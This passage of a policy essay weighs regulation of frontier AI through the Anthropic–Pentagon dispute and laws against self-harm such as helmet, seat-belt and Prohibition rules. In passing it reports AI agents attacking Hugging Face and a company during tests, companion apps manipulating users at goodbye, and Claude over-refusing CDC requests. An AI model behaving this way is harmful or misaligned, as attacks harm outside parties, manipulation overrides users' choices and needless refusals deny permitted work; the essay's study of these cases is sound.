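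**Legislatures.** Congress could write limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would address the complaint that nobody elected Anthropic. The Pentagon's own policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. Congress also needs to word its laws carefully. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's argument that the 2018 law was "aimed at hostile foreign actors", but legislators wrote "any person". National Law Review warns that, under the court's interpretation, a software company could count as a risk merely because it can send out updates.

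Competition among developers limits what any one executive can do, but it is a poor check on a government that needs only one willing supplier. Suppose each developer has an independent 80 percent chance of refusing an abusive request. The chance that the government finds no willing supplier is 80 percent with one developer but only 33 percent with five (0.8⁵). Several developers are a better check if the army must divide important tasks among their models, because a plotter would then need to corrupt more than one model.

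Davidson and his co-authors suggest that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, forbid its use for partisan purposes, and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also suggest that contracts require models to follow the law. These rules would bind every supplier equally, so a developer would lose nothing by being principled. However, Hegseth also used contracts to impose the opposite rule, so Congress would have to make these rules law.

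A model that refuses illegal orders will sometimes refuse legal ones too. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A similar mistake during a missile attack could kill people, so the refusals would need to be few, clearly defined and tested with the army in advance.

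### One administration and one company

Much of this dispute was unusual. Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth announced the designation on social media four days before he signed it. Anthropic was also an unusual target because it had campaigned for AI regulation that the administration disliked and had enough money to fight in two courts at once.

The Pentagon behaved very differently in 2018, during Trump's first term. After thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, Google decided not to renew the contract. The Pentagon found other suppliers and did not blacklist Google. Google then promised not to build AI for weapons but dropped that promise in February 2025, so self-governance did not provide a lasting check either.

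Other features of the dispute could recur under any government. Armies dislike suppliers' restrictions, and judges hesitate to interfere in wartime. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that the ruling could be used against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs. A later administration would inherit that power unless the full court or Congress took it away.

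The state's different roles also strengthen one another. A company may hesitate to refuse the Pentagon if another department can take its newest model offline, as happened to Anthropic in June. This is a reason to limit emergency powers over AI, but it hardly applies to milder regulation. For example, a law that requires developers to report incidents doesn't give the military any say in what their models will do.

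Congress could also keep purchasing disputes separate from security powers by requiring evidence of deception or hostile intent before the government labels a domestic supplier a supply chain risk. It could also require a hearing first, unless an attack is under way. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude, and could still exclude a company that hid a backdoor in its software.

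## Seat belts, motorcycle helmets and Prohibition: laws against self-harm

The third argument for regulating frontier AI starts from laws that restrict people for their own good. Philosophers have debated such laws since Mill attacked them in 1859, and economists have measured the effects of several.

*Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts a restriction as paternalistic only if the person's own good is the sole reason for it. Few laws fully meet that condition. Many supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, wanted to protect drinkers' wives and children as well as the drinkers. Dworkin also separates pure paternalism, which restricts only the people it protects, from impure paternalism, which restricts others too. A seat-belt law is pure in this sense, but Prohibition was impure because it restricted brewers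 and bar owners to protect their customers.

### Mill's objection and his exceptions

Mill's harm principle, in *On Liberty*, protects risky conduct even when it affects other people, provided they accept the effects. Mill thought adults usually know their own interests better than officials do, and that choosing for oneself is valuable even when one chooses badly. He applied this to alcohol, arguing that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, though a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. He also opposed a British campaign to copy Maine's prohibition law.

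Mill made two well-known exceptions. In the first, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and nobody has time to warn him. *On Liberty* allows anyone to seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, others may only warn him, unless he is a child or temporarily unable to think clearly. Riding a motorcycle without a helmet is also risky rather than certain to cause harm, so Mill would presumably have allowed only a warning.

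The second exception is slavery. Mill would not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave, because that person would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. This exception is hard to limit. A rider who dies of a head injury also loses all his later freedom, so the same reasoning could justify making him wear a helmet. Mill could answer that the rider only risks this loss, while the person who sells himself makes it certain. But then the case for interfering would depend on the size of the risk, and Mill wanted a firmer rule.

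Mill's trust in people's judgement is also open to criticism. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected in 1963 that Mill assumed everyone had the settled desires of a middle-aged man.

### Would people agree to the law in advance?

In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. One is that interference usually does more harm than good, which leaves room for exceptions. The other is that free choice has value in itself, but Dworkin thinks even this argument permits some paternalism, such as a restriction that preserves a wider range of later choices.

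Dworkin's own test is whether rational people would agree to the restriction in advance. They know they can be lazy or careless and give too little weight to distant dangers, so they might accept a seat-belt law as insurance against their own weaknesses. He also requires the government to prove that the harm is real and how likely it is, and to choose a method that doesn't restrict liberty if one exists, even if it is expensive.

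These limits are sensible, but the agreement is imaginary. Some riders know the risk, dislike helmets and would refuse. Saying they would have agreed if they were more rational comes close to saying their preferences don't count. Dworkin's encyclopedia entry distinguishes a weak paternalist, who corrects only mistakes about how to reach one's own goals, from a strong one, who also overrules the goals. A weak paternalist can justify forcing a seat belt on a driver who values safety but forgets to buckle up, but can't justify forcing a helmet on a motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind in his hair.

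Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler avoid this problem by recommending "nudges", which change how people see a choice without removing any option or adding much cost. A chime that reminds drivers to buckle up is a nudge, but a fine for driving without a seat belt isn't.

### Soft and hard paternalism

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg judged such laws by whether the choices they restrict are voluntary. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines soft paternalism as the view that the state may restrict a dangerous act only if the person has not chosen it in a substantially voluntary way. On this view, officials may stop the man at the bridge to find out whether he knows about the danger, but if he does and still wants to cross, they must let him. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

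The difficulty is deciding how voluntary a choice has to be. Hardly anyone makes a fully informed choice about a risk, so a strict standard would permit almost any law against self-harm, while a loose one would permit almost none. Motorcyclists who travel to a state capital to campaign against helmet laws have clearly thought about the matter, so a soft paternalist should leave them alone. Michigan came close to this position in 2012, when it let riders go without a helmet if they were at least 21, had extra medical insurance, and had either gained two years' experience or completed a safety course.

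### Does self-harm always cost others something?

Another defence of these laws is that nobody harms only himself. An injured rider needs an ambulance and a hospital bed, and may leave a family without an income. On this view, helmet laws would fall under Mill's own harm principle.

The argument is true, but it also applies to mountaineering and a bad diet, which cost other people money too. Mill replied that society should tolerate such indirect costs for the sake of freedom, unless the person breaks a specific duty, such as supporting his children. Some indirect effects also benefit other people. Economists found in 2011 that repealing helmet laws increased the number of organ donors who had died in road accidents by about 10 percent. Nobody thinks this is a good reason to repeal a helmet law, which suggests that the cost to others was never the main reason for having one.

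The public cost can also be small. After Florida relaxed its helmet law in 2000, hospitals billed public and charitable sources about $10.5 million over 30 months for riders with head injuries, according to Ulmer and Northrup (2005), in *Evaluation of the Repeal of the All-Rider Motorcycle Helmet Law in Florida*. The state had about 293,000 registered motorcycles, so the cost was:

- Per year: $10.5 million ÷ 2.5 = $4.2 million.
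- Per motorcycle: $4.2 million ÷ 293,000 = about $14 a year.

This leaves out long-term care and lost income, which could cost much more than the first hospital stay. But if the hospital bill were the only problem, Florida could have charged riders $14 and let them ride without helmets. People who still want the helmet law are mainly worried about the riders' safety.

### Helmets

*Helmets for preventing injury in motorcycle riders* (Liu, Ivers and colleagues, 2008) combined 61 observational studies of riders who had crashed. Helmets cut the risk of head injury by 69 percent and the risk of death by about 42 percent. The review found no good evidence for opponents' claim that helmets cause neck injuries. Researchers could not ethically assign riders at random to crash without a helmet, so part of the difference may be because careful people wear helmets and also crash at lower speeds. The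 effect on head injuries is too large and consistent for that to explain most of it.

Helmet laws appear to reduce deaths even though some riders may ignore them. *Differences in outcomes of mandatory motorcycle helmet legislation by country income level* combines thirteen studies and suggests that the odds of death fell by 29 percent after the laws took effect.

The American repeals are a better test, because the same state had a helmet law and then repealed it. In 1967 the federal government began using highway money to press states into passing helmet laws, and almost all had one by 1975. Congress dropped the pressure in 1976 after motorcyclists lobbied against it, and fewer than 20 states now require all riders to wear helmets.

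Florida exempted riders aged 21 and over with at least $10,000 of medical insurance from July 2000. Ulmer and Northrup report that 515 motorcyclists died there in 1997 to 1999 and 933 in 2001 to 2003, a rise of 81 percent, compared with 48 percent nationally. Motorcycling was becoming more popular, so the repeal did not cause all of this. They estimated its effect in two ways:

- Monthly deaths rose by an average of 9.1 after the repeal, or about 109 a year, in a statistical model that took registrations into account. Deaths in neighbouring Georgia, which kept its law, did not change significantly.
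- Registrations rose by 33.7 percent, which would have raised yearly deaths from 181 to 242 if nothing else had changed. The actual figure for 2002 was 301.

The second comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it compares a single bad year with an average. Yearly deaths averaged 280 in the 30 months after the repeal, 38 more than expected. The repeal therefore probably caused about 40 to 110 additional deaths a year. Some of the new riders may also have taken up motorcycling because they no longer needed a helmet.

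In *Florida's weakened motorcycle helmet law*, Kyrychenko and McCartt measured deaths per 1,000 motorcyclists involved in crashes, so that changes in motorcycling's popularity would not distort the result. The rate rose from 30.8 to 38.8, or by 26 percent, while helmet use fell from nearly 100 percent to 53 percent. *Fact and Fiction Regarding Motorcycle Helmet Use, Associated Injuries, and Related Costs* gives the US road safety agency's estimate that a helmet prevents 37 percent of riders' deaths, which implies a rise of 28 percent. The two figures are a little closer than one would expect, because about a third of Florida's riders had been wearing helmets that did not meet the federal standard and probably protected them less.

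Arkansas, Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas had repealed their laws shortly before Florida. Deaths rose in all four, and Ulmer and Northrup found a statistically significant effect of the repeal in every state except Arkansas.

None of this refutes Mill. About half of Florida's riders stopped wearing a helmet when the state let them, so they evidently disliked helmets enough to accept some extra danger. The figures show how many more riders died as a result, but a follower of Mill would say that the choice was theirs to make.

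### Seat belts and careless driving

Sam Peltzman, who criticised American drug licensing in 1973, made a similar attack on car safety rules in 1975. He argued that drivers who feel safer drive faster and less carefully, which endangers pedestrians and may cancel out the lives saved inside the car.

Seat belts allow a test of this idea, because a belt protects people in the car directly but can affect pedestrians and cyclists only by changing how people drive. If Peltzman is right, more pedestrians and cyclists should die when belt use rises.

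Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), studied all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 1983 to 1997, when nearly all of them passed belt laws at different times. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful, so Cohen and Einav used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. Deaths inside cars fell, and deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not change significantly. They estimated that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's estimate of 5,536.

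Earlier tests had mixed results. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin, for example, found that more people outside cars died after Britain made belts compulsory in 1983. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated Cohen and Einav's study with 22 more years of data and newer statistical methods. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent, and most calculations showed no rise in deaths outside them. But in three of the four calculations that gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose after states tightened enforcement.

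A simple calculation leaves room for a little of Peltzman's effect. Suppose a belt cuts a person's risk of death by 45 percent, in the middle of the range from laboratory studies, and a law raises belt use from 30 to 52 percent, which is typical of the stricter laws. If everyone carried the same risk, deaths would change as follows:

- Before: 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 = 0.865 of the deaths that would occur without belts.
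- After: 0.52 × 0.55 + 0.48 = 0.766.
- Reduction: about 11 percent.

The actual reduction was 5 to 9 percent. Some drivers may have become less careful, or the most reckless drivers may have ignored the law. Cohen and Einav cite evidence that cautious people are more likely to comply, so the second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the gap. Peltzman was right that drivers can respond to a safety rule, but their response was much too small to cancel the benefit of belts.

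### How much did Prohibition reduce drinking?

The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks from January 1920 but did not ban drinking them. There are no published sales figures for illegal alcohol, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from deaths, mental health records and arrests. Drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level. Over the next several years it recovered to 60 or 70 percent, and it remained at about that level just after the ban ended.

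By these estimates, Prohibition had some success, since a fall of a third is large for any health policy. But the ban may not have caused all of it. Many states had already banned alcohol, and wartime rules had restricted brewing and distilling. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that state bans had hardly any effect on deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that national Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it.

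Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* defends the ban on the grounds that Americans continued to drink less for many years after it ended. Miron and Zwiebel think drinking returned to roughly its old level within about a decade. Even if the return took longer, the ban was not the only possible cause, because many people could not afford much alcohol during the Great Depression.

### Murder and the black market

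Prohibition could have raised the murder rate, because a bootlegger could not sue a supplier who cheated him and might shoot the supplier instead. It could also have lowered the rate, because people who drink less start fewer drunken fights. Researchers disagree about which it did.

*Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* (Miron, 1999) looked at national figures for most of the twentieth century and concluded that banning alcohol and drugs had substantially raised the murder rate. But national figures make it hard to separate the effect of the ban from other changes in the 1920s. *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?* (Owens, 2011) compared states that banned alcohol at different times and found no increase on average. Owens attributes the violence of the period mainly to changes in the population, and thinks that fewer drunken killings offset the gang murders (LSE's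 *Evidence from prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market* (2014)).

Livingston, in *Murder and the Black Market*, helps to reconcile these results. He compared American cities, using arrests for drunkenness as a measure of how much people drank. There were more murders for each arrest under Prohibition, and the total number of murders fell only in cities where arrests dropped by at least a third. This implies that a given amount of drinking led to about 1.5 times as many murders as before. Combining that with Miron and Zwiebel's estimates gives:

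- Early Prohibition: 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45 of the earlier number of alcohol-related murders.
- Later Prohibition: 0.65 × 1.5 = 0.98, or almost no change.

This calculation is rough, because arrests also depend on how hard the police try. But it shows how a ban can reduce violence while people obey it and lose that benefit when they start drinking again. A milder restriction could also create a black market. In the 1890s South Carolina made itself the only legal seller of liquor, and the economist Bodenhorn found that murders rose by 30 to 60 percent in counties that enforced the law more vigorously.

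### Poisoned alcohol

Factories still needed alcohol during Prohibition. The government had long made manufacturers add poisonous or unpleasant chemicals to industrial alcohol to stop people from drinking it to avoid the liquor tax. Bootleggers stole it and tried to remove the chemicals, often badly. Over Christmas 1926, sixty people went to Bellevue Hospital in New York after drinking tainted liquor, and 23 people died within days, according to National Geographic's *Americans knew their booze was poisoned—and drank it anyway*.

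The government responded by making the alcohol more dangerous. A formula introduced in 1927 contained more wood alcohol, which can blind or kill, and TIME reported that it was twice as poisonous as the old one. Officials expected people to stop drinking when they heard about it, but deaths from adulterated alcohol rose from 400 in 1926 to 700 in 1927, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?* (2019).

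Charles Norris, New York's chief medical examiner, held the government morally responsible for the deaths. He admitted in a milder statement that nobody knew how to make alcohol unfit to drink without making it more or less poisonous, as quoted in *Prohibition in the United States* by the Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project. This difficulty is a better excuse for the original policy than for the decision to add more poison after people had died.

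The often-repeated figure of 10,000 deaths from poisoned alcohol during Prohibition has a doubtful source. At 400 to 700 deaths a year, the total over 14 years would be 5,600 to 9,800. Many of those people probably died from drinks that criminals had made or mixed badly, and the Treasury played no part in those deaths. Even so, a law meant to protect drinkers led officials to put them in greater danger, which is the best example in Prohibition's history of what Mill feared.

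### Why belts and helmets worked better than Prohibition

| Condition | Seat belts | Helmets | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of obeying | A few seconds | A helmet and some discomfort | A habit or a business |
| Can police see a breach? | Usually | Yes | Rarely |
| Substitutes | Almost none | Flimsy helmets | Smuggled, home-made and industrial alcohol |
| Public consent | Grew over time | Broad, but many riders objected | Weak in cities |
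| Profit in evasion | None | Very little | Very large |

Three laws are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since Prohibition did badly on all five. Differences within each law are more informative.

**Visible breaches.** Some states let police stop a driver for not wearing a seat belt, while others let them fine him only after stopping him for something else. Cohen and Einav found that the first kind of law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points and the second by about 11. In Florida, motorcyclists under 21 still had to wear helmets after the repeal, but police cannot easily judge a passing rider's age. Deaths in this group rose from 35 in the three years before the repeal to 101 in the three years after, and the proportion not wearing helmets rose from 26 to 45 percent.

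Nobody gets rich by helping people avoid wearing seat belts, but under Prohibition a bootlegger could make a fortune and spend some of it on bribes and guns. The ban also encouraged bootleggers to sell spirits, because a bottle of whiskey is much easier to hide than the same amount of alcohol in beer. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that beer prices rose by more than 700 percent and spirit prices by 270 percent, which pushed drinkers towards spirits.

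**Burden of obeying.** This condition is easy to overrate, since wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort and most Americans still did not wear one before the law required it. But when a rule is this easy to follow, a small fine or a reminder can be enough to change people's behaviour. A small fine would not have persuaded a brewer to close his brewery or a heavy drinker to stop drinking.

**Public consent.** Prohibition had enough support to change the Constitution, but much of that support came from outside the big cities. Only two of the 64 cities in Livingston's study chose to ban alcohol in the decade before 1920, and state legislatures or Congress forced the ban on the rest. Seat-belt rules also needed public consent. The federal government required many new cars of the 1974 model year to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled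 up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement in 1974. New York passed the first state belt law in 1984, and within about another decade almost every state had one.

Helmet laws met the other conditions fairly well but lost political support because the people they restricted were organised and angry. Louisiana restored its law in 2004, five years after repealing it, but most states that repealed their laws have not restored them.

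## Whether the comparison with self-harm laws fits powerful AI

A company training a frontier model has little in common with a motorcyclist who won't wear a helmet. But people can harm themselves by using AI, developers would be among the victims of a global disaster, and some developers want a rule to protect them from their race with each other. The comparison with self-harm laws has to be tested separately for each of these situations.

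### People who harm themselves with chatbots

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a friend, lover or confidant. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a character on the app Character.AI. His mother sued the company, which agreed to settle in January 2026.

New York, California and China now have rules for such chatbots. The table shows the version of China's rules that its internet regulator drafted in December 2025.

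| | New York | California (SB 243) | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Reminder that the chatbot isn't human | At the start and every three hours | If it could fool a reasonable person; every three hours for known minors | Also a warning after two hours of continuous use |
| Users at risk of suicide | Refer them to crisis services | Refer them to crisis services | A human takes over the conversation |
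| Children | No separate rules | Limits on sexual content | A guardian must consent to emotional companionship |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Regulators can suspend the service |

Mill could have accepted most of this. His objection to protecting people from themselves did not cover children or people temporarily unable to think clearly. Adults in New York and California can still talk to an AI companion all night, and a reminder every three hours doesn't force them to stop.

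The evidence about AI companions is mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. But they also found that six popular companion apps replied manipulatively to roughly 40% of the 1,200 goodbyes they examined, for example by making the user feel guilty about leaving. In experiments, such replies raised people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. These replies work against a choice the user has just made, so a law against them would protect the user's freedom. The Chinese draft required apps to let people leave easily, but the two American laws don't deal with this.

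There is less reason to think reminders work. Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, and most users know they are talking to a machine. The rules about suicide have a stronger basis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, showed signs of planning or intending suicide. ChatGPT may not have caused any of this, since about one in 20 American adults seriously considers suicide each year. But referrals to a crisis line could reach many people who need them.

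These laws are reasonable, but they do little to justify government control of frontier AI. A companion app can run on a small, cheap model, so the harms these laws address don't require a frontier model. Reminders to users also won't stop a powerful model from helping somebody attack a hospital's computers.

### Developers who would die too

If a model killed everyone, its developer's staff would die as well. Someone might therefore compare them to riders who risk their own necks. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff:

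- People exposed to the risk: about 8.2 billion.
- People exposed for each member of staff: 8.2 billion ÷ 5,000 = 1.64 million.

A one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone would mean 820,000 expected deaths, of which only half a death would be among the developer's staff. Almost all the risk falls on other people, so the harm principle can justify a law without any appeal to paternalism.

By choosing to use a model, customers accept some of its faults, but not the risk that it will escape from a test. People who have never used it haven't accepted that risk either.

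The danger to their own lives doesn't give developers much reason to be careful, either. At the US transport department's figure of $13 million per life, avoiding a one in 10,000 risk of death is worth $1,300 to each employee, and avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth $130,000. Some AI researchers earn far more than that a year. Most would probably demand more than this to accept a large risk, because they also care about their families, but someone with valuable shares in the company could rationally take a gamble that the public would refuse.

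The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a company taking a meaningful risk of killing everybody should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear plants and airliners. He thinks a neutral third party should have to approve that case.

Opponents can reply that the harm is uncertain and that everyone shares the benefits. Mill allowed the law to intervene where there was "a definite risk of damage", and nobody can calculate the risk from AI the way an engineer calculates the load on a bridge. The benefits could be enormous. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and notes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

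About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. The delay would still reduce expected deaths if it cut the chance of AI killing all 8.2 billion people by more than 0.07 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8.2 billion). If AI would prevent half of all deaths, that threshold would be about 0.4 points. These calculations leave out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for delay. They also give all deaths equal weight, whatever the person's age.

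The reply is a serious argument about whether a delay would be wise, but it doesn't show that the developers should make the decision. In 2026, Nick Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for people who would otherwise die, but a surgeon who believes in an operation still needs the patient's consent.

### Hockey players who want a helmet rule

Some people want a rule that binds them. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, starts with professional ice hockey players, who skated without helmets even after a stick fractured the skull of Ted Green of the Boston Bruins. Some players feared ridicule or thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the other players didn't. He thought nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear them.

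Green's teammate Don Awrey promised to start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said. Television viewers in Boston could see that he hadn't.

A hockey player can consistently vote for a helmet rule and skate without a helmet, because he votes for everybody but skates only for himself. Developers in a race face the same problem. Mill imagined a similar case in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), in which factory workers would all be better off with a nine-hour day but couldn't get it without a law, because anyone could earn more by working ten hours while the rest worked nine.

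The evidence only partly supports the hockey story. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) says players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots, but Schelling's example began with one unnamed player quoted in a magazine. Helmets also became common without a rule, and about 70 percent of players were already wearing them when the National Hockey League required them for new players in 1979.

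### Who is asking for limits on AI?

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, makes an argument like the hockey player's. It says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and that nobody is willing to stop alone.

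But the signatories asked for less than the hockey player did. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they disagree about pacing. John Schulman would prefer companies to design the system voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but would rather plan for it than react in a panic.

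Their signatures are also public, so an employee may sign to please colleagues or refuse for fear of annoying a manager. A secret ballot of all staff at the leading developers would be better evidence of what employees want.

Amodei went further in September and said developers must slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Two things changed his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

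1. Each developer gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which OpenAI promised to match. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could hold back what they developed (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding models back would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a company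 can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

In his November essay, Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked instead for a law that includes speed limits on self-improving AI.

### Zuckerberg's dissent

Mark Zuckerberg doesn't think developers need an agreement. In *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), he argues that people will refuse to use AI agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable for harm. Meta delayed its Muse assistant for several months to work on safety and did not ask its rivals to wait. He also says Meta uses most of its computing power for products rather than for a race towards self-improving AI.

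The delay is evidence for his view. If being careful attracts customers, there is no dilemma for a law to solve. But customers want an agent that obeys them, and an obedient agent can be dangerous to everyone else, for example when the customer is a criminal. Liability also stops working when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. According to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*, one of Meta's own models attacked a real company during a test in August.

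Zuckerberg has as much at stake as Amodei. In August, when Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, he argued that delaying American models by even a month could help foreign ones overtake them. By October, he said Meta had reached the frontier.

### Can the others slow down without Meta?

Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that a slowdown is only as strong as its weakest link, so Meta's refusal could prevent one entirely. Schelling's article suggests a more exact approach, which is to look for the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else does.

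Suppose there are seven developers. Being careful costs a developer 3, and each careful developer makes all seven better off by 1, including itself.

- Nobody is careful: each developer gets 0.
- Four are careful: each of the four gets 4 − 3 = 1, and each of the others gets 4.
- All seven are careful: each gets 7 − 3 = 4.

A developer gains 2 by being fast instead of careful, whatever the others do. But developers can all come out ahead by signing a binding agreement if at least four of them sign, however much they resent the three that don't.

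Forlini's claim would be right if a group had to include all seven to be worthwhile. Schelling uses whaling to show how free riders can ruin an agreement. If enough ships hunt without limits, the whales disappear no matter how many others hold back.

AI has some of both problems. If four of seven developers monitor their tests properly, there will be fewer attacks like the one on Hugging Face. But if the main danger is that one company will build a machine nobody can control, a single company outside the agreement may be enough to cause it. Meta's refusal therefore matters less for a rule about testing than for a slowdown in research.

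Carlsmith describes a more hopeful case. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if one country rushes while its rival waits, and 10 percent if both wait. A country that wants to survive may then prefer to wait, provided it trusts its rival to do the same. It therefore needs inspectors to check that the rival is waiting more than it needs fines. But Carlsmith says this fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will rush anyway.

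### Are the requests sincere?

It is fair to be suspicious when a leading AI company asks for limits on AI progress. A helmet rule in hockey treats both teams alike, and the next game starts at 0–0, but a limit on AI progress could keep today's leaders ahead. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* notes that Anthropic wants a way to slow a race in which it is a front-runner. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay, and warnings about a very powerful product may attract investors. Amodei says coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

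An agreement to slow down could also work like a cartel, in which companies restrict what they sell and charge more for it, so the government, and not just the companies, should set the terms.

Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt small developers, though Lawfare reports that startups doubt such exemptions spare them the burden. The companies' leaders also disagree about what kind of body should oversee AI, which makes a shared plan to capture the regulator seem less likely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency that can block models, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, and Altman wants an international forum led by the United States.

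The best evidence that AI developers are sincere is what they give up before a law forces them to. Anthropic gave something up when it delayed for six weeks. It probably gave up less by hosting embedded evaluators, and thezvi complains that companies have withheld some of the access they promised evaluators in order to protect trade secrets. Employees who hold shares and still ask for the power to slow down are risking some of their own money.

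Most of these people are probably both sincere and self-interested. Their self-interest is no reason to reject their proposals, because the hockey player who asked for a rule was protecting his own head too. But legislators should judge each clause by what it does for people outside the industry.

### What does the public want?

Developers make up a tiny part of humanity, and a request from them can't show that everyone else agrees. Polls suggest that most Americans do want more control:

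- In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9 percent preferred speed.
- In an October 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent said nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever.
- In an NBC News poll of March 2026, 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34 percent thought the opposite.
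- In the exit poll of November 2026, most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and large majorities opposed a data centre in their community (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)).

The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral pollster, and Gallup didn't ask people how many cures or jobs they would give up. The exit poll is the hardest to interpret, because people may oppose a data centre for its water and electricity use without having any opinion about superintelligence. Lau and colleagues report that AI and data centres mattered a lot to more than half of voters in another exit poll, by NBC, but it is unclear what policy those voters wanted.

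Many of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots every week tell pollsters they are worried. They may be like the hockey players, since one person gains nothing by giving up a chatbot that everyone else uses. They may also like chatbots more than they admit. The polls are good evidence that the public would accept rules, but weak evidence that it would accept an expensive pause.

### Dissenters and other countries

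Mill would let humanity take whatever risks it liked with AI if humanity were one person, but a majority can't consent to a risk of death for the minority in the way that a climber consents for himself. John Rawls made a similar objection to utilitarianism in 1971, that it treats a society as if it were a single person.

The objection also applies to a slowdown. If a majority of healthy people votes for a two-year delay, a cancer patient may lose her only chance of a cure. Her right to vote against the delay isn't enough to make it fair to her, because she will be outvoted. A fair law would give reasons for the delay, set a date on which it ends unless legislators renew it, and exempt medical research that doesn't require a more dangerous model.

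When the National Hockey League made helmets mandatory, it let players who already had contracts sign a waiver and keep playing without one. The last of them retired in 1997. The league could allow this because a player without a helmet risked mainly his own injury. No law could give a frontier developer the same waiver, because the developer would be signing away other people's safety.

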